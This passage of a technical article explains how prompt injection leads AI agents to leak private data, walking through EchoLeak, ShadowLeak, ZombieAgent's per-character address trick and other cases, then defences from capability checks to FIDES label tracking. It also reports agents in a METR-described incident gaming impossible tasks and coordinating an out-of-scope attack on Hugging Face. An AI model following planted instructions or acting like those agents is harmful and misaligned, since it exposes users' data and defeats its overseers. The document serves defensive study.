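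In the first version, the system prompt didn't restrict access to records, and Doe asked for another patient's history and got it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the prompt stating that the assistant could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But the assistant still retrieved and displayed another patient's records when Quarkslab gave it a web page about a diabetes study with a hidden comment that described those records as necessary for the analysis.

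Finally, Quarkslab went back to the original prompt and changed the tool. The tool now compared the requested patient number with the one in the login session, which the model can't alter, and refused the request if they differed. The attack failed even though the prompt no longer contained any restriction. A simpler version takes no patient number and always returns the logged-in user's records, so the model can't select another patient.

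Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and reported no success rates. A newer model might well ignore the hidden comment. The check in the tool would work with either model, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds.

Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem and not an AI problem. That is true of the medical assistant, because Doe has no right to see other patients' records. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy in just this way. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the problem arises when

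(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can open the personnel database, but the employee can't. The fix is to check the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

This cure does not help in the Dana case, because the user is allowed to read the order total and send email, so the user's permissions cover the harmful call as well as the legitimate one. The supplier lacks that authority, but no program checks the supplier's permissions because the supplier never logged in. The developer could still use Quarkslab's simpler fix and stop the model from choosing the recipient, for example by giving it a tool that only sends email to Dana. Users with less predictable requests would need a more flexible rule for the recipient.

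### The Model Context Protocol's confused deputy

Developers often connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server offers tools and a client program uses them. The MCP documentation describes a different "confused deputy problem", which concerns logging in and which an attacker can exploit without fooling a language model.

Some MCP servers are proxies that give many client programs access to a third-party service such as GitHub. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one program to act on their account with another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

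- The proxy uses one fixed ID with the third-party service, whichever client it is serving.
- New clients can register themselves with the proxy.
- The service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record that the user has approved the proxy.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client.

Suppose a user has already approved the proxy for normal use. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, lists an address they control to receive login codes, and gets the user to click a link. The third-party service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy completes the login and sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the service as that user.

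As in Hardy's case, the attacker chose the destination and relied on someone else's permission, here the user's earlier consent. But here engineers can tie the permission to the destination. *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each self-registered client before it forwards a login request. Under the security guidance, the consent page must name the client and show the address where the tokens will go, and the proxy must reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

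The specification also forbids a server from accepting tokens issued for a different server, or from passing a client's token on to a service behind it. That service might otherwise accept the token as if the server in front had already checked it.

Developers have made these mistakes in real products. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes similar flaws in remote MCP servers. The company reported them in July and August 2025, and vendors fixed them in late September. OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes another in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP applications. FastMCP's proxy didn't properly check the user's consent when GitHub returned a login code, and GitHub skips the consent page for clients the user has approved before. Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw.

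Fixing the login doesn't protect the order total. Even if the office assistant reached its mail tool through a proxy that follows all these rules, it could still email the outsider, because the user consented to the client program and not to each message it sends.

### An inherently confusable deputy

The login flaw and SQL injection both have structural fixes. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that prompt injection may never have one. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and became rare once better defaults spread. Much like Narisetty and colleagues, David C reasons that a language model, unlike a database engine, has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a fix to enforce.

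David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete cure, and suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can eliminate an ordinary confused-deputy flaw, but with a language model they can only make an attack less likely and less harmful. They should plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

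This argument applies to current models, and an architecture that reliably kept instructions and data apart would weaken it. The argument also leaves the usual remedy for confused deputies largely intact. Hardy's compiler couldn't tell whose wishes it was serving either, and he proposed giving it less authority rather than making it a better judge. That can work with a language model too, because the program that enforces the limit doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement.

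David C agrees that safeguards outside the model should constrain what it can do, and passes on a simple rule from an online discussion. Under this rule, a model has only a party's privileges while it is processing text from that party. In the Dana case, the assistant would lose access to the finance folder as soon as it read the supplier's message. This would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from completing the task unless the developer split the work between separate components.

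Less drastic limits let agents do more of their useful work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their monitor with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 45 workflows containing attacks. Data leaked in 38 of them (84%) without the monitor and in 9 (20%) with it. The monitored agents also completed all the legitimate tasks in matching runs without attacks. All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read.

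Much of this benefit may come from listing the permitted destinations. In a separate set of 26 attacks designed to stay within an agent's authority where possible, 18 leaked data with no defence, and 3 leaked data with either the capability monitor or a fixed list of allowed destinations. The monitor did better than the list in other situations, such as when a worker tries to send data after the user has cancelled the task. The result also depends on keeping the grant narrow. In another test, none of 45 attacks got through with a minimal grant, but 30 did when the grant included one unnecessary external destination.

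*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) narrows authority further by issuing permission for each tool call. In its banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds. The token alone isn't enough, because it permits a transfer to any recipient, including the attacker. *AgentCap* therefore adds a check that rejects a recipient who appears only in untrusted text. The paper tests the combination on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent. The last column shows how much these defenses reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

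| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run with the benchmark's own attacks, so the zeros are weak evidence of how the policy would fare against attackers who know it and look for gaps. For AgentDojo, the researchers also had descriptions of the user tasks when they wrote the policies, whereas a company rarely knows in advance everything its staff will ask for. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy didn't cover the argument the attacker had chosen. The results don't separate the effects of the narrow tokens and the recipient check, but they show that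 a model can be fooled fairly often without the attacker getting what they want.

### Telling injection from other causes

An agent can also cross a boundary when no outsider has planted anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the automated scorer worked.

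A company that finds a suspicious tool call in its logs needs to know what kind of failure caused it. Better filtering of incoming mail might stop an injection, but it won't stop an agent from cheating on an impossible task.

The natural test is to run the agent again without the untrusted text and see whether it still makes the call. If the agent usually makes the call with the text present and almost never without it, the call depends on the text. If it makes the call about equally often either way, the cause is probably elsewhere, such as in the user's request or the model's training. Because a model's output varies from run to run, estimating these rates takes several runs. MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice, instead removes the user's request and keeps the outside text.

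The test should give the right answer in the Dana case. Without the supplier's message, the assistant would presumably still email Dana the order total, although it would have nothing to summarise. It would have no reason to write to the outside address, which appears only in that message. An investigator should therefore compare the tool and the recipient between runs, since the wording of the email to Dana would change anyway.

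The test works less well when the user has asked the assistant to deal with whatever the supplier wants, because every useful action, including an honest reply that quotes the new order number, then depends on the supplier's text. The full title of *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes this problem, in which causal evidence makes legitimate tool use look like an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) tries to avoid it by counting a call as driven by untrusted text only if the call needs more influence from that text than the user's task warrants, but someone still has to decide how much influence a vague request warrants. *CausalArmor* (2026) makes the question more manageable by applying it mainly to privileged tools, such as those that write or send, and by treating each tool result as a separate piece of untrusted text.

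Even a clear test result doesn't always identify the original cause. The agents in the Hugging Face incident read one another's messages, and Narisetty and colleagues' strict rule treats other agents' output as untrusted. In 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs, Wijk and colleagues found assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Without those messages, some agents might never have joined the attack, so the test could identify untrusted text as the cause even though no outside attacker had written any.

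A hidden backdoor in the model could be mistaken for prompt injection. Mellafe Zuvic describes models that have been tampered with so that a trigger phrase produces an action the attacker chose. If the phrase arrived in an email, removing the email would prevent the action, but the fault would still be in the model's weights. A gate that refuses payments to unapproved accounts would block the payment whether the cause was an injection or a backdoor, so a developer can install one before anyone knows which it was.

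## How private data leaves through ordinary tools

In the Dana example, the order total leaves by email. Removing the email tool would prevent that, but an assistant can also leak data by loading an image, opening a web page or adding an event to a calendar. Any tool can leak data if it can write somewhere the attacker can read. The Hacker News reports that the security company Praetorian got assistants to reveal their system prompts by writing them into form fields. Praetorian warned that any field, log, database entry or file an agent can write to could be used to leak data in the same way.

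Opening a web page also counts as writing, because the program sends the page's address to a server, and whoever runs the server can record it. If the assistant has added the order total to the end of the address, an attacker who runs the server has the total before the page loads.

Researchers have demonstrated leaks like this in several widely used assistants. In each case below, the assistant was allowed to read the data, so permission checks passed, as they do in the Dana case.

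| Case | Where the attacker's text arrives | Data reached | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | The user's mail and files | An image loaded through Microsoft Teams | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | An email | Gmail | A web request from OpenAI's servers | By early September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | An email or a shared file | Gmail, other connected services, saved memories | Requests to a fixed list of addresses | December 2025 |
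| Calendar flaw, Google Gemini | A calendar invitation | Private meetings | A new calendar event | By January 2026 |
| Claude chain | A link that fills in the chat box | Past conversations | An upload to Anthropic's own service | One flaw of three by March 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link | Mail, security codes, files | A request through Bing | June 2026 |
| Shared package store, ChatGPT | A prompt or shared conversation | Gmail | Notes attached to software packages | OpenAI retired the store |

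### Leaving through a permitted service

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs found, listed as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email leads Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. Outlook or Teams loads the image automatically, which sends the address and the details in it outside the company. Copilot couldn't send email, and the employee didn't have to click anything.

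Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email was worded to get past it. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in one particular format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams preview service that fetched any address it received. The data therefore left the company through Microsoft's own server.

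Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025) instead describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

A year later, Varonis (2026) described SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws that let an attacker extract data from the same product after a single click from the user. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* identifies one of them as a flaw in Bing that let an attacker make Bing's servers send a request. Microsoft patched the chain in June 2026 and rated it 10 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*.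 Closing the Teams route had not protected against a similar weakness in another Microsoft service.

In the Claude attack chain, the permitted address belonged to Anthropic. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes the attack, which the security company Oasis found. Claude runs code in a sandbox that blocks outside sites but allows connections to Anthropic's programming interface. The attacker's hidden text includes a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude searches the victim's past conversations, puts what it finds in a file and uploads the file to that account. The data moves from one customer to another without leaving Anthropic. A rule that checks only the address would allow the upload, but one that also checks the account key could block it.

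A link opens a new chat with the hidden text already in the prompt. When the user presses Enter, Claude receives that text as the user's own request. Narisetty and colleagues, who treat the user's typing as trusted, conceded this weakness. By March 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw and was working on the other two. According to breached.company's *The Lethal Trifecta Strikes*, the company PromptArmor had already used the upload route in January to take files from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, two days after its launch.

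Miggo Security exploited the Gemini flaw by sending its target a calendar invitation with instructions in the description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the sender of the invitation could see the new event. The data crossed the boundary between private and shared calendar entries without a web request, so a filter on outgoing web traffic would not have helped. Google has since fixed the flaw.

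Check Point Research found that data could pass between ChatGPT customers through a shared software store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments that can't contact one another or the open internet. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and a container could attach notes to items there that another customer's container could read. The attacker left instructions in these notes and collected the victim's Gmail data from the same place. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports that the only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had used Gmail.

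### How a fixed list of addresses carries data

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack that hides instructions in an email as tiny or white-on-white text. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise the day's mail, it followed the instructions and opened an address the attacker controlled, adding private details to the end of that address. The simplest version worked about half the time, and more persuasive wording worked more often. Because OpenAI's servers made the request, it did not appear in the network logs of the victim's company.

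Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw in June 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, while SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI confirmed a fix on 3 September. Both may be right, since a company can patch a flaw weeks before confirming the fix.

OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this by supplying complete addresses in advance, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT could spell out a secret by opening these addresses in the right order, which the new rule allowed because ChatGPT did not change any of them.

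The attacker learns something from which address ChatGPT opens. If there are k addresses and each is equally likely, one request carries log₂ k bits of information, and m requests carry

m × log₂ k bits

With Radware's list, each request carries log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. If the order total in the Dana example has six digits, it has at most a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. Sending it one digit at a time takes six requests. A more efficient code would need only four, since four requests allow 37⁴, or about 1.9 million, combinations.

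OpenAI's rule slowed theft. One request could previously carry a whole passage, but a 10,000-character document would now take 10,000 requests. Limiting the number of requests could therefore protect long documents, but the limit would have to be very strict to protect a password or a price. Shortening the list of addresses doesn't help much. With two addresses, each request still carries one bit, and 20 requests are enough to send the order total. Even with one address, the agent can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total is above 500,000, by opening the address or leaving it unopened.

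The requests may reach the attacker out of order. Radware solved this by making several numbered copies of each address, so the attacker could put the characters in order. Covering ten positions takes 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. Each request from this longer list carries more bits, but the extra bits only give the character's position.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent in mid-December 2025, nearly three months after Radware reported it. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT would no longer open links from emails unless they were publicly well known. This kind of rule is better because it restricts where a request can go and not just how ChatGPT forms the address. However, it would probably also block an honest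 supplier's link to a new invoice.

ZombieAgent exposed a similar gap in ChatGPT's memory, the feature that saves information between conversations. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. Radware shared a file that made ChatGPT save instructions to its memory. After the user opened the file in ChatGPT just once, ChatGPT followed those instructions before answering each later message.

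The Hacker News describes Reprompt, an attack that bypassed a safeguard against data leaks in the consumer version of Copilot. The safeguard checked only the first request, so the attack had Copilot perform each action twice. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Leaks behind a harmless answer

A user who checks the assistant's answers will probably miss these leaks. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by recording an agent's network requests as well as its replies. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and fetched a preview of any link the user mentioned. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The researchers planted instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, and placed a secret in the agent's context.

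The agent sent data to the attacker in 423 of 480 runs (88%) on pages with planted text. In 95% of those 423 runs, its visible answer was harmless. It never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs on ordinary pages, so the planted text must have caused the leaks.

In half of the 480 runs, the instructions were to split the secret into four pieces and send each separately. A filter that looks for a complete password would miss these pieces, but splitting made the attack less reliable. Data left in 185 of these 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the instructions were to send the secret whole.

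Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one of the most effective versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs with a recorded attempt | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted sites | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
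| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the model to a list of permitted sites gave the clearest result. The model tried to leak the secret every time, and a program outside the model blocked every attempt. But the attacker's site was not on the list. EchoLeak and the Claude chain both sent data out through permitted addresses, so the test provides little evidence about attacks like those.

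The two content filters also run outside the model, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries to send something, yet the recorded attempts fell to 23.3% and 0%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter checks for them, but they don't explain how it could know about the filter. The drop may instead come from how they counted attempts.

The overall leak rate also depends on conditions that favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, and the system prompt contained little besides the tool format. But the researchers used simple attack text and did not adapt it to the defences. They also tested only one model. The study gives good evidence that data can leak even when the answer looks harmless, but it does not show that 88% of attacks would succeed against a current commercial assistant.

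### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

The named cases above are all demonstrations by researchers, and more appeared in the second half of 2026. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's Grok that begins when a user asks it to summarise a web page. Grok then sends the user's chats and other personal data to an address the attacker controls. The researcher reported the flaw in June, and it still worked in August.

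Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click really came from the user, so another browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attack did not require any planted text. This is also a confused deputy problem, but the fault is in ordinary code and could be fixed there.

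Attackers are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports by Google and Forcepoint of instructions found planted in live web pages. Google searched a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails with hidden text for AI assistants. The attackers designed these emails to manipulate both the recipients and their assistants.

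None of these reports confirms that a criminal has stolen private data through an assistant. This is only weak evidence that such thefts are still uncommon, because a victim might never find out. An attack like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on the victim's network, and the assistant's answer may look normal.

Agents have leaked real users' data without any reported attacker. According to The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. An agent can use these sites to put a picture online, but other people may be able to see it.

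### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

These thefts are possible when an agent can reach private data, reads content an attacker may have written, and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, even if the model still follows planted instructions. The office assistant has all three, and removing any of them makes it less useful.

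Without access to the finance folder, the assistant could still summarise the supplier's message for Dana, but the user would have to add the order total. If it had the folder but not the supplier's message, it could send Dana the total but not the summary. Reddy and Gujral mention the same drawback for Copilot, which may miss relevant information if it can't use mail from outside the company.

Removing every way for data to leave is the hardest option to carry out completely, though it seems the least disruptive, since the assistant could still show the user a finished email to send. EchoLeak worked on an assistant with no email tool, so the developer would also have to stop the chat window from loading outside images and check every other tool for places an outsider can read. Lan and colleagues argue that asking the user to approve every web request instead removes much of the benefit of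 using an agent, and that users often can't tell whether a request is legitimate.

Meta published a similar rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should provide some other reliable check.

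The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that don't reveal any data. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one attack got an assistant to mark a deadline notice as read and leave it out of a summary. No private data left the mailbox, so the trifecta doesn't cover the harm, but Meta's rule would still require supervision.

An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still do damage. For example, an agent with no access to private data might read messages from the public and update a company's opening hours online. A planted message could get it to publish the wrong hours. The rule would allow such an agent unless the company counted its website as a sensitive system. The company might reasonably decide the risk was small enough to accept.

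The rule applies only within a single session, so a developer could seem to satisfy it by dividing the Dana task in two. In the first session, the assistant reads the supplier's message and writes a summary. In the second, it reads the summary, opens the finance folder and emails Dana. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but the summary may still contain the planted request, which would give the second session all three. ZombieAgent carried instructions between conversations through ChatGPT's memory, and researchers have shown with ServiceNow's assistants that instructions can also pass between agents. To apply the rule correctly, the developer would have to treat the summary as untrusted, even though the company's own assistant wrote it.

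## Labelling data and checking it before a tool runs

Access checks can't stop the leak in the Dana case because they evaluate each operation separately. They don't record that a figure in an outgoing email came from the finance folder, or that the recipient's address came from a supplier. Information-flow control tracks these origins by attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the labels along as a program works on the data, and checking them before anything leaves.

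### A lattice of labels

Dorothy Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. Most access controls of the time governed who could open a file and ignored where its contents might travel afterwards. Denning's model separates the right to read information from the right to pass it on. It needs a set of labels and two pieces of notation, written here with the symbols that later papers use:

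- A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B.
- A ⊔ B, the join of A and B, is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

Denning derives the properties of the order and the join from the need for consistency. If a program may copy a value from a to b and from b to c, a ban on copying it straight from a to c achieves nothing, so the order has to be transitive. The join must be at least as restrictive as each of its inputs. Otherwise, a program allowed to store a + b in some file, but not a, could set b to zero and store a anyway. If A and B may each flow to C, a program can copy both there and combine them, so their join should be allowed to flow to C too. The join is therefore the least restrictive label to which both A and B may flow. A finite set of labels with such an order, a lowest label and a join for every pair is a lattice.

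The simplest example is the military scale of unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, where the join of two labels is the higher one. A label can also be a set of tags. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a report that draws on the medical and financial records carries both tags and may only go somewhere cleared for both.

Some labels stay fixed and others change with the data. A file's label can rise when a program writes more secret data into it, but a person's clearance should stay fixed. Otherwise, as Denning points out, an unclassified user could gain a higher clearance by reading top secret data.

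### Secrecy and integrity

Working at the MITRE Corporation, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known rules for secrecy. Bell dates the work to 1972–1975 in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005). In Denning's notation, a process with clearance p may read from a only if a ⊑ p, and may write to b only if p ⊑ b. Data can then travel from a to b only if a ⊑ b.

The restriction on writing stops someone with a top secret clearance from editing an unclassified file, because a program running on that person's behalf might copy secrets into it. Denning found that ADEPT-50, another system of the period, did not prevent such copying. According to its published description, a process with top secret clearance could write to an existing file with a lower label, regardless of what it had read before.

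Kenneth Biba turned these rules upside down to protect integrity. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise them, a subject (a running program, for instance) may not read data below its own integrity level without dropping to that level, and may not write to anything above its level. The drop is called the low-water-mark rule. Lecture slides from Purdue University write it as

i(s) ← min( i(s), i(o) )

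where i is the integrity level, s is the subject and o is the object it has just read. A program that reads one untrusted file becomes untrusted, and it stays untrusted however many trusted files it reads afterwards. It can no longer take actions that require high integrity.

The slides also cover Biba's ring policy, which lets a subject read anything and keep its integrity level. This is reasonable only if the subject can be relied on to process its inputs correctly. An ordinary AI agent follows something like this policy. The office assistant, for example, reads the supplier's message and keeps all its tools. But a language model can't be relied on in this way.

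David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This informal rule resembles Biba's low-water-mark rule but, read literally, is stricter. Both would stop the assistant from taking a consequential action, such as sending mail, after it reads the supplier's message, but the informal rule would also stop it from opening the finance folder.

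Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. Ray (2018), in course notes from Colorado State University, explains that their rules would conflict on a single scale. The secrecy rules let data move only upwards and the integrity rules let it move only downwards, so data could never move between levels.

### Labels and checks in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. FIDES replaces the program that runs the agent loop and leaves the model unchanged. Each label consists of an integrity level and a set of readers.

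The integrity level is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U, and the join of two levels is U if either is U. The reader set lists everyone who may see the data. Data may flow to a label with fewer readers but not to one with more, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a common, simpler alternative with two confidentiality levels, public and secret.

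Costa and colleagues begin with a basic agent that tracks labels but hides nothing from the model. It works as follows:

1. Every message and tool result carries a label. A tool can label its whole result or each field separately, so the body of an email can be untrusted while its timestamp is trusted.
2. The label of the context is the join of the labels of everything in it.
3. Whatever the model writes, including a tool call, takes the label of the context. The model may have used any part of what it read, and the program can't tell which.
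4. Before a tool runs, the program checks the labels of the call and its arguments against a policy.
5. The tool's result takes the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and the data the tool read.

The policy in step 4 can contain two checks. The trusted-action check applies to tools with consequences, and allows a call only if

label of the call ⊔ labels of all its arguments = (T, any readers)

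The permitted-flow check applies to tools that send data somewhere. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who can read the channel, it allows the call only if

R ⊆ S

Used alone, the permitted-flow check would stop the agent from sending data to anyone outside the reader set, but an attacker could still steer the agent through prompt injection. The trusted-action check alone would let the agent send a secret to someone outside the reader set, but only if no untrusted text could have prompted the action. Costa and colleagues consider such a release intentional. A developer who wants the strictest protection would require both checks.

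### The Dana task, step by step

In the running example, each item's labels depend on who wrote it and who may see it. "Staff" means everyone at the company, including the user and Dana.

| Item | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | Staff |
| The supplier's message | U | Staff and the supplier |
| The order total | T | The user and Dana |

(FIDES would by default treat the user's request as public. Restricting it to staff makes no difference to the result here.)

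Suppose the basic agent runs the task, with both checks on the email tool and none on the two tools that read. At the start, the context contains only the request, so the context's label is (T, staff).

The assistant reads the supplier's message. The tool call came from a context labelled (T, staff), and the message itself is labelled (U, staff and the supplier). The result takes the join of the two:

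(T, staff) ⊔ (U, staff and the supplier) = (U, staff)

This result enters the context, whose label becomes (U, staff). The assistant then opens the finance folder. That call now carries an untrusted label, but opening the folder has no consequences outside the agent, so the program allows it. The order total comes back with the label

(U, staff) ⊔ (T, the user and Dana) = (U, the user and Dana)

The total is now marked untrusted, even though finance staff wrote it, because untrusted text may have influenced which file the assistant opened. The context has the same label, and so will any email the assistant writes from here on.

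| Proposed email | Trusted-action check | Permitted-flow check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order total, to the outside address | Fails: the context is untrusted | Fails: the recipient isn't the user or Dana | Blocked |
| The summary and the order total, to Dana | Fails: the context is untrusted | Passes: Dana may read everything in it | Blocked |

The program stops the leak without having to recognise the planted request, even if the model is completely fooled. But it also stops the email the user asked for. The trusted-action check depends on where text came from, and any summary the assistant writes for Dana comes partly from the supplier. Removing the planted request wouldn't help, because the supplier's message would still have the same label.

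### Label creep

Security researchers call this label creep. A join can only keep a label the same or make it more restrictive, so the longer a program runs, the less it is allowed to do. Denning describes several systems from the early 1970s with this property. One of them, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, labelled each process with the join of the labels of everything it had read. The basic agent labels its context in the same way.

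The reader set shrinks in the same way. Once the order total is in the context, the assistant may write only to the user and Dana. It can't email another colleague the delivery date, even if the email doesn't mention the total.

Changing the order of the steps helps a little. The assistant could open the finance folder first, while the context is still trusted, and email Dana the total before reading the supplier's message. Both checks would pass. But it couldn't then send her the summary, so the user would get half of what they asked for.

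### Hiding results in variables

FIDES reduces label creep by keeping restricted data out of the context. If adding a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the program stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the model can still read the trusted parts of a result. When the model uses the name as an argument in a later tool call, the program substitutes the stored value with its original label attached.

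This would be enough if the user had asked the assistant to forward the supplier's message unchanged, but a summary requires a model to read the text. FIDES therefore uses a second model, the quarantined model, which reads the contents of variables and has no tools. The planning model, which chooses the actions, writes a question for the quarantined model and names the variables to look at. The program stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the context and the variables used. Willison proposed this split in 2023. A later design, CaMeL, also uses it, with a planning model that writes its plan as code.

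With hidden variables, the Dana task goes differently:

| Step | New item and its label | What the planning model sees | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Request: (T, staff) | The full text | (T, staff) |
| The assistant reads the mail | Message: (U, staff) | A variable name | (T, staff) |
| The assistant opens the folder | Total: (T, the user and Dana) | A variable name | (T, staff) |
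| The quarantined model writes the summary | Summary: (U, staff) | A variable name | (T, staff) |

The planning model now calls the email tool with Dana's address as the recipient and the variables summary and total as the body. The call and the recipient are both trusted because they come from a context containing only the user's request and variable names. The permitted-flow check passes because Dana may read the contents of both variables.

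The trusted-action check above would still block the email, because it covers every argument and the summary is untrusted. Hiding the data allows a finer check. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the call and the recipient to be trusted, while allowing the body to be untrusted. Under that rule, Dana gets her email. The basic agent can't use this rule, because everything it writes, including Dana's address, has the same label.

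The planted request reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send mail. The planning model never reads the outside address. If something else caused it to use an address from the message, that address would be in a variable labelled U, and the check on the recipient would reject it.

The attacker can still affect what Dana reads. The quarantined model might follow planted text and return an empty or misleading summary, and labels don't make the summary accurate. But the total should arrive intact, because the program inserts it directly. If the planning model had used the quarantined model to write the whole email from both variables, the supplier's text could have altered the total too.

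### Letting the planning model see a little

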